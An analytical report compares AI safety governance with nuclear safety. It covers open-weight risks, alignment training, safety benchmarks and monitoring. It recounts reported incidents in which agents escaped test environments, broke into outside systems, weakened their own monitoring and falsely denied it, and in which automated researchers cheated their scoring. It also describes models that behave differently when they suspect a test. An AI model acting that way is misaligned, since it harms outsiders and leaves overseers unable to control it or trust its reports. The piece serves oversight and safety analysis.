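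*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves hazardous biology sentences in the training data and puts a special marker in front of them, because hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect. The aim is to teach the model which questions it must refuse while preserving its knowledge of the related science. The safeguard is then in the model's answers rather than its training data, so it protects people only as long as the model keeps refusing.

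### What open weights change

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter the training data, check every conversation and close the account of someone who misuses the model. If it publishes the weights, filtering the training data is the only one of these safeguards it has left.

An open-weight model keeps its refusals when it is released, but a little further training can remove them, as the first section noted. The refusals may also be weak to begin with. According to TechInformed, the British and American testers found that K3's protections did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. A classifier is a separate program on the company's servers, and Bogen and colleagues point out that an open-weight model cannot supply such outside checks by itself. Whoever runs the copy has to add them, and a person who intends harm has no reason to do so.

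Once a model has been downloaded, as Baptista explains, its developer has less ability to restrict who uses it, monitor what they do with it or update its protections. Filtering the training data protects for longer than refusals because someone has to add the missing knowledge to the model, rather than just bring back knowledge that was hidden.

Tiered access gives the developer of a closed model some flexibility that filtering lacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its model and keep the missing knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public model and keep a complete version for vetted laboratories.

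Somebody still has to decide whom to trust. A university laboratory can fairly easily prove what it is, but a self-employed security researcher may have no employer to vouch for her. Criminals can steal trusted users' accounts, and some may be approved as trusted users themselves. The company also must collect the right information in advance. Anthropic had to withdraw two models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality, as the section on railways described.

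### How separable the uses are

Good and bad uses of AI are easiest to separate in narrow fields where dangerous knowledge is rare, and hardest where attackers and defenders need the same skills:

| Field | Dangerous knowledge | Overlap with honest work | What remains to be done after the answer | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Much of it secret | Small | Obtain bomb material and build a device | High |
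| Biology | Partly in published papers | Considerable | Skilled laboratory work | Medium |
| Computer security | Widely taught | Nearly complete until an attack begins | Often little more than running a program | Low |

These grades apply to models that a company runs itself. Publishing the weights lowers every grade, but it lowers the grade for nuclear weapons least, because secrecy and the shortage of bomb material do not depend on the developer. Disinformation probably belongs below computer security, because an honest campaigner and a propagandist both want persuasive text, and the difference between them is often whether a claim is true or who is really making it.

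Even for conversations about nuclear weapons, a classifier's result is much less certain than an inspector's measurement of uranium. The classifier estimates the purpose of a conversation from its wording, which the user can change. Klyman and Piliero are therefore right that AI has no equivalent of the 5 per cent enrichment limit. But they are wrong to conclude that nothing separates AI's uses, because in some fields developers can block most dangerous requests with little effect on honest users.

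In computer security, permission is probably the most useful way to separate good uses from bad ones. A bank can prove that it owns the system it wants to test, and the model's developer could require that proof before letting the model attack the system. Banks already do something similar when they hire human testers, who sign a contract listing the systems they may break into.

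## Alignment training: safety work that also improves the product

Most alignment training makes a language model more useful to nearly everyone, although refusing a request makes it less useful to the person who made it. The third step of the four-step argument depends partly on this overlap between safety work and product improvement, which covers only some of the work that AI developers do for safety.

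### Training from human feedback

A model that has only learned to predict the next word makes an awkward assistant. If someone types "Explain how a pump works", it may continue with more exam questions, because lines like that on the internet often come from exams. OpenAI's GPT-3 had this problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with it. The company called the resulting models InstructGPT and used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

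OpenAI hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For 33,000 requests, the model produced several answers and the contractors ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
3. The main model practised on 31,000 requests. The reward model scored its answers, and the training adjusted the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

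The reward model turns opinions into numbers. If it gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a contractor will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a contractor will prefer the first is 50 per cent. The chance rises to 73 per cent if the first answer leads by one point and 95 per cent if it leads by three. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. The main model can then be trained without a person reading every answer.

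A contractor might prefer an answer because it is clearer, more accurate or less offensive. The reward model combines these reasons into a single score, so training does not separate safety from usefulness.

Contractors who compared the models' answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. It invented information in 21 per cent of cases on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

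The training also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some ordinary next-word training. So the method made the model more useful without improving its results on these tests. Customers cared more about usefulness, because an ability is of little use to someone who can't get the model to apply it.

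### When safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models do better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. If so, a company could engage in what they call safetywashing by training a larger model, reporting its higher scores and presenting an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety.

The researchers compared 26 chat models on 12 tests of abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and medical knowledge. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so the researchers could combine the results into one capability score. They did this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. The score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between models.

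They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and minus 100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. Two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent, and the researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low. A higher safety score always means a safer model in these results:

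| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its refusals | −31% |
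| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

GPQA is one of the safety tests because researchers use it to study how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Scores on about half of these tests closely tracked the models' capability.

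The figure for weapons knowledge is unsurprising, since a model that knows more biology will know more dangerous biology. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise right and wrong, but worse on the sycophancy test, which measures whether it tells users what they want to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may generally follow capability more closely than tests of behaviour, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

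How closely calibration tracks accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy because it also improves when a model is right more often. A measure without this effect had a correlation of only 20 per cent.

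These correlations show that more capable models get higher scores on some safety tests, but not that safety work makes models more capable. To find out whether it does, a developer has to compare the same model before and after the safety work, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

Later studies found further problems with the tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models differently. One score from BBQ, a bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. It is often the only bias result companies report when they release a new commercial model.

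*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7 per cent of its warnings are correct because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although they could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

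Small samples are another source of error. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −64 per cent between two safety scores, but with 18 models it was 2 per cent. Ren and colleagues used only 26 models, so their correlations of around 30 per cent could also be due to chance.

The newer studies do support the finding that greater capability can make behaviour worse. In Wang and colleagues' fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge were more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several other tests that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack. It also finds that agents often recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway.

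### Which safety work has other uses

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind describe the company's plans for preventing severe harm from very capable systems. They separate misuse and misalignment from plain mistakes, in which a system causes harm without knowing that it will. The first remedy they list for mistakes is a more capable model, so in that case safety work and product development are the same thing. Most of their plans concern misuse and misalignment, where the overlap varies:

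| Safety work | What it is for | What else the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Making the model follow its developer's intentions | A product that does what customers ask |
| Interpretability | Finding out how a trained model reaches its answers | Occasional ideas for better models |
| Monitoring | Catching misuse and harmful actions by the model | Fewer accidents in customers' systems |
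| Dangerous-capability tests | Finding out whether a model could help cause severe harm | Very little |
| Security of model weights | Preventing theft of the model | Protection of its main asset |

Dangerous-capability tests are the closest of these to a containment building. Hardly anyone buys a model because tests found that it didn't help with making a virus, and a bad result may delay the launch. An inspector could require more of these tests without making the model any more powerful.

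Securing a model's weights is more like a reactor's emergency cooling, because it protects the owner's property as well as the public. A company will pay for this security up to the value of what it could lose, which may be too little if the thief is a foreign intelligence service and the stolen model is good at attacking power grids.

It is harder to predict whether interpretability research will improve the product. Its main purpose is to find faults that testing misses, such as a model deceiving its users. But *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) mentions a team that increased how much text a model could handle at once and said this "would not have been possible" without ideas from interpretability. The paper argues that such side effects probably don't matter much, because so many other people are already trying to build more capable models.

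Monitoring is useful to a company whose customers give agents access to their databases, but it costs money and slows the system down. Shah and colleagues want monitoring to work even if alignment training has failed, so they treat the model as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who might steal. They limit what the model can reach and check what it does.

Alignment training is safety work that also improves the product, but this is much less true of dangerous-capability tests. Safety measures in nuclear plants vary in the same way, with some helping production and others doing almost nothing for it.

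### Obedience to a bad user or owner

Alignment training can make a model more useful for harming people, because a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful instructions better. A nuclear plant's containment building has no effect on what the plant's owner can do to other people.

Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and gave names and reasons. OpenAI never planned to release that version, and it added refusal training before the launch.

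Refusals can protect the public from a user, but they offer little protection from whoever controls the model. Guest and colleagues call a malicious developer a "bad principal". A government that wanted to watch its citizens could train a model to do it, and better alignment techniques would make the model do it more reliably. In the past, such a government needed thousands of officials to read letters and follow people. Some of those officials refused or warned the victims, which a fully obedient model would not do.

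A developer could train a model to refuse certain orders even from its owner, but an owner with the weights and enough skill can retrain it to obey. Protection then has to come from outside the model. Guest and colleagues suggest keeping malicious groups away from the largest collections of chips and preventing the theft of weights.

Alignment training is still useful despite this problem, because an unaligned model can cause an accident even when its owner is good, and might when its owner is bad. But the training mainly protects against accidents, which makes it a safety measure in nuclear terms, and a country also needs security measures.

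### Safer systems, deployed sooner

Safety work can also raise the total risk by leading a company to release a system it would otherwise have kept back. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley".

Suppose a company would earn $10 billion from launching a model, and its customers would gain another $10 billion. A disaster would cost the company $50 billion, which is everything it owns, and would cost society as a whole $1,000 billion. The company profits on average if the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent, but society benefits only if it is below 2 per cent, so the valley is the range from 2 to 20 per cent.

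If the chance of a disaster is 30 per cent, the company keeps the model back. If safety work lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the company launches the model, at an expected cost to society of $100 billion for a benefit of $20 billion. Society would have been better off without the improvement, unless the work continued until the chance fell below 2 per cent. A regulator who could refuse a licence would remove the problem by preventing a launch until then.

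Competition makes the problem harder to analyse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a new technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that the model combines features of nuclear arms races and patent races. Each state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

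In one of their examples, the two rival states are only mildly hostile and one is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back from using it. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both always use it. Research that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall risk. Once both states always use the most powerful version, making it safer does reduce the overall risk, because they cannot become any less cautious.

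In the model, bitter rivals take large risks anyway, so safety improvements are more likely to help them. More generally, *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that when nobody is using the riskiest technologies yet, risk compensation can reduce or reverse the benefit of making them safer.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for safety research. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. A disaster can happen only when the leading company's system is more advanced than safety research can handle.

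Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest case, the disaster rate is constant whenever a company is ahead of safety research. If that rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race, and no stable arrangement keeps them both at a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing at every opportunity is no longer stable. Either outcome is possible between these two values.

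With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half the companies' top speed, the two values are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to 80% of the companies' top speed, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a disaster rate of 0.45, the companies race when safety research is at the slower speed. At the faster speed, they can keep to a safe pace, and constant racing is not stable. Faster safety research helps because a company that limits itself to the speed of that research gives up less growth.

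Both models imply that making a technology less dangerous can encourage haste. Fudenberg and Koh add that safety research can encourage restraint if it raises the level of capability that companies can safely reach. A patch that makes a reckless launch slightly less likely to end in disaster may encourage haste, while a method that works on the next generation of models may encourage restraint.

These results are about idealised players, and nobody has shown that AI companies behave like them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from people in a laboratory. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponents had just done.

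### Who pays for safety

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has long argued that safety is part of building anything properly. He compares AI to civil engineering, which has no separate field for bridges that don't fall down, because staying up is part of what makes a bridge good. If he is right, companies will pay for safety work without being forced to because it also makes their products more useful, just as railways paid for brakes that also let them run faster trains.

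The history of InstructGPT supports the view that alignment training also improves the product. Customers wanted a model that followed instructions and made fewer things up, and OpenAI's rivals soon trained their models in similar ways, though no law required them to.

But the owner of a bridge loses the bridge if it collapses, and everyone can see the collapse. Guest and colleagues explain that an AI company has weaker incentives to prevent a catastrophe because it would bear only part of the losses, while it keeps much of the profit from a launch. A lower risk of catastrophe is also harder to see than a more useful product, and a company that spends heavily on reducing the risk may fall behind one that doesn't.

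Training from feedback also rewards answers that merely look right to the person judging them. Guest and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot that was supposed to pick up an object learned instead to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the people rating it. Customers can make the same mistake, since someone who enjoys agreement may prefer a sycophantic model and keep paying for it.

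Russell's reply therefore works best if the worst failures of future systems resemble the everyday failures that annoy customers now. A model that ignores formatting instructions might have the same fault as one that ignores an order to stop, in which case fixing the first would help with the second. The reply is weaker if the worst failures are rare or the model hides them, because then no customer complains until it is too late.

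Guest and colleagues conclude that governments and charities should support the work that reduces risk the most relative to how much it makes AI more useful, since companies already have a reason to do the rest. Their examples include training models not to seek more power than a task needs, and building small misaligned models to study how they go wrong. They admit that experts disagree about which projects qualify.

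### Automated alignment research

Unprofitable safety work may at least be getting cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

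Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received its scores and saw what the other agents had tried. Each score was the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that the method had closed. If a model was honest under pressure 40 per cent of the time and training raised this to 70 per cent, the method had closed half the gap. Each method was scored on several tests, and it received zero unless it improved the model on all of them.

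A separate program rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or skill at following instructions, so the agents could not succeed by making a model too weak to deceive. They also could not copy answers from a stronger model. Most of their methods trained the model on text it had written.

For all ten failures, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

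That comparison gives the agents an advantage. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test it and try again. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. But five agents working for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost only $960 plus the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one person's time.

The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In other cases they disguised a plan that broke the rules. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts.

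In an early test on a much larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

If this kind of work stays cheap, cost is a poor excuse for not fixing a known failure, even one whose fix would not bring in customers. But the agents need a score to optimize, so if a test measures the wrong thing, as BBQ may, they would get better at the wrong thing faster. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using several tests for each failure, and found that improving on only one did not carry over to others. They also limit their conclusions to failures that people can already measure.

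Much alignment research has no score, so people have to judge whether an argument or experiment is convincing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated researchers could therefore produce work that looks sound but contains errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone, and developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. Engineers can check a containment building by pumping air into it and measuring how much leaks out, but nobody yet has an equally direct check on whether a model is aligned.

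## Proposals to run AI companies like nuclear plants

Since nobody can yet check directly whether a model is aligned, a developer also needs safeguards that work when alignment training has failed. OpenAI's safeguards failed repeatedly in 2026, mostly while the company was training or testing its models. In October, a former member of OpenAI's safety team argued that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants.

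### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

The best-known incident happened in July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical accounts of the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

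Outsiders heard about the Hugging Face attack much sooner than about the earlier incident involving a wiki. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it followed the usual procedure for a security breach and told the public about the attack the day after it began working with Hugging Face. It had regarded the wiki incident as misalignment similar to examples it had already shared. The company now accepts that it needs to disclose misalignment more widely. A misaligned system resembles both an accident and an attack (see the first section), and the label a company chooses can change how quickly the people affected find out.

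On 16 September OpenAI published six cases from training and evaluation in which models tried to hide mistakes, made up data or acted without permission. It promised to disclose such cases systematically. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes the company's view that alignment and monitoring are not good enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

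By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Four days after that, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI told ABC News that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

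The number of published cases cannot show whether the agents were becoming more dangerous, because OpenAI had just begun to disclose such cases systematically. Calculating an accident rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

One safeguard did work. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex from October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised limits and the other of whether it reported its own actions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont,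 2026). OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the previous week.

Customers want agents that keep working after an error message, but an agent that never gives up may treat a deliberate restriction as another error to get around. The training that made GPT-6.1 Astra a better product may therefore also have made it less safe, the reverse of what happened with InstructGPT. OpenAI voluntarily cancelled the launch at its own expense. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November.

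### David Robinson's argument

Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, explained his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026. According to an AFP report in Japan Today, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing severe risks. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* adds that he is not a programmer. His team wrote the documents that explain each model and its risks to outsiders. He is therefore a better source on how the company works than on the workings of its models, but his argument is mostly about the company.

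A safety staffer who quit OpenAI writes that the company "has thrived by trial and error". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) summarises his case that this approach makes some failures inevitable and that the stakes rise as the models become more capable. He blames the recent mistakes on how quickly and flexibly people at the company work. He thinks governments should require redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning, so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he writes, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

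LeCun would reply that engineers made airliners safe by trial and error. But engineers can test an engine on a stand, where an explosion does not harm passengers. OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders while the company was still testing them, and trial and error is much less attractive when the trials can injure people who never agreed to take part.

Nuclear engineers had the same problem when they began building experimental reactors, and at first they dealt with it by keeping the reactors away from cities. From 1949 the US government tested them in the Idaho desert. On 3 January 1961 an operator at a small army reactor there, SL-1, pulled the central control rod about 50 centimetres out by hand, when the job required about 10. The power surged and the explosion killed all three men present. The design had allowed one person moving one rod to set off a runaway reaction. Designers afterwards made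 sure that a reactor would stay shut down even with its most powerful rod fully withdrawn, rather than relying on operators never to make that mistake again.

Testing an AI agent on an isolated computer is like testing a reactor in the desert. Unlike a reactor, though, an agent can look for a way out, so the developer has to protect the isolation itself. Nuclear plants use a simple practice called independent verification, in which a second person separately checks an important valve after a worker sets it. A developer could likewise have a second person confirm that a test computer has no route to the internet before anyone starts an agent on it. This check takes a few minutes and works the same way whether the model is for writing poems or finding security flaws.

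AI companies would find it harder to copy the nuclear industry's slow planning. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September and had released its successor by November, while American regulators now have 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. A review of that length would outlast several versions of a model. But a company can use the same test computers, permissions and monitoring for many models. It could plan this shared infrastructure slowly, and change it only after a formal review, even if it kept releasing models quickly.

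In response to Robinson, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. OpenAI also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. That promise comes closest to what Robinson wants, but OpenAI itself decides how much it can safely manage.

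### Safeguards that fail together

Robinson's layers would help only to the extent that they fail independently. As explained in the section on reactors, even a small share of common failures can cancel most of the benefit of adding layers. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, suggest using the same idea to judge the strength of AI guardrails. They are particularly interested in common-mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software.

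A developer can partly measure whether two safety layers tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and a classifier that checks its answers misses 5 in 100 dangerous answers. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, 5 in 10,000 dangerous requests would get past both layers. Testers can check this by running the classifier on only the requests the model wrongly answered. If it misses 40 per cent of these, 40 in 10,000 get past both layers, eight times as many as if the errors were unrelated.

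The usual engineering remedy is diversity, which means building the layers differently. A developer could use another company's model as the monitor, but companies train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text, so the two may share weaknesses. A layer that is not a model is more likely to be independent. For example, a password that expires after an hour stops working no matter how persuasive the agent is. Such a layer can have its own faults, but it will not fail by misreading a sentence as the agent did.

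The cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring are a different problem from two layers failing at the same time, because the agents disabled the monitoring that was meant to catch them. Aircraft designers deal with a physical version of this problem. When an engine breaks apart, the fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. McDermid and colleagues use this as their main example of a "particular risk", a single failure with far-reaching effects. Designers therefore run backup lines along different routes. The equivalent precaution for AI is to give an agent no permission to change the systems that monitor it, even when its task is to maintain other software on the same computers.

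An agent may still find a way to get such permission. It can also search for a way past the remaining layers, whereas fragments of an engine hit the second hydraulic line only by chance. Layers still help, because defeating several takes more steps than defeating one, and each step gives a monitor another chance to notice. But the probability that a layer fails depends partly on how capable the agent is, so a developer cannot assume that a probability measured on last year's model applies to a new one.

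McDermid and colleagues also propose a way to notice weak layers early. Google DeepMind planned safety cases that would keep the number of incidents below a set level. McDermid and colleagues point out that any number above zero seems too high for catastrophic harm, and suggest that a developer could instead count each time a safeguard has to act. Suppose the last of three monitors stops an agent twice in one month and twenty times in the next. Nobody has been harmed, but either the agents are misbehaving more or the first two monitors are catching less. Aviation regulators study near misses for the same reason, and both methods are limited because nobody can count the cases that every layer missed.

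### Models that suspect a test

In the essay, Robinson also warns that models are getting better at noticing when people are testing them and might behave differently in use. The UK's AI Security Institute has since found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

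Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model never misbehaves. If every scenario counts, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3 per cent. If testers can trust only the 40 scenarios in which the model gave no sign of suspecting a test, the limit is 3 divided by 40, or 7.5 per cent. The limit may be higher still, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

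A model that considers the possibility of a test does not necessarily behave differently as a result. How much its suspicion matters also depends on how often it suspects a test in ordinary use. Suppose it suspected a test in 96 per cent of tests. If it also did so in 90 per cent of real tasks, good behaviour under suspicion would mean good behaviour nearly everywhere. If it did so in only 5 per cent of real tasks, the tests would provide very little evidence about real use. The developer therefore needs to measure suspicion in real use as well as in tests.

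In Anthropic's tests inside a deliberately weakened enclosure, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the enclosure in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). But the newer model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The lower rate may mean that the model behaves better in general, or that it has become better at recognising when it should behave well.

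A nuclear plant's control-room crew will follow the manual more closely when an inspector is watching. Plants therefore also record automatically what the instruments showed and what the operators did, so that someone can check an ordinary night shift afterwards. Logs of an AI agent's real work can serve the same purpose, provided the agent cannot edit them.

### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

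A nuclear operator has to convince a regulator that its plant is safe, and in Britain it does this with a safety case. A safety case depends on a stated use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home its main danger is hurting a frail resident, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, who need to be able to disable it before they come close. Even a car part is hard to assess without knowing how it will be used. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that might go on one axle or on each wheel, and analysing every possible arrangement was more complicated than analysing an actual car.

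AI developers have partly got round this by arguing about one type of harm across all uses, instead of all harms in one use. McDermid and colleagues describe a few standard forms these arguments take. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that control measures would prevent it, or that the model could cause it but is trustworthy enough not to.

Anthropic argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of that claim on 20 October. The review is the closest the industry has come to an outside check of a safety case.

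METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

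In effect, METR accepted the argument from inability and doubted the other two. But the argument from inability stops holding as models improve. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse did no serious damage because the reactor was at low power, and an inspector could truthfully have reported that the risk that day was low. A similar fault at Three Mile Island, which had been running near full power, led to a meltdown.

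The review was still useful because METR could read confidential material and publish an unfavourable opinion of it, which a customer or a rival could not have done. But unlike a nuclear regulator, METR could not refuse Anthropic permission to release anything.

### How INPO works

Less than a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, although no law required them to. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member.

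INPO's teams include experienced staff on loan from other plants. They spend about two weeks watching operators in the control room, following maintenance crews and interviewing managers. They compare what they see with the industry's best practice rather than with the legal minimum, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

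After an inspection, INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The heads of the other utilities see the ratings, but the public does not. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings where chief executives learned in front of their peers how their plants had done. Executives found it harder to dismiss the judgment of peers who ran better plants than that of government inspectors, whom they could write off as bureaucrats.

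Staff speak more openly to inspectors in confidence, but confidentiality also keeps useful information from people who live near a plant. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, sued the NRC to obtain INPO's reports on safety events. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep the reports secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily on that condition.

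Reactor owners also face financial pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. If an accident cost $5 billion beyond the private insurance, owners would pay about $53 million for each of some 94 reactors, including those a thousand miles away. Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that the industry founded INPO because it realised after Three Mile Island that this law made plant owners insure one another.

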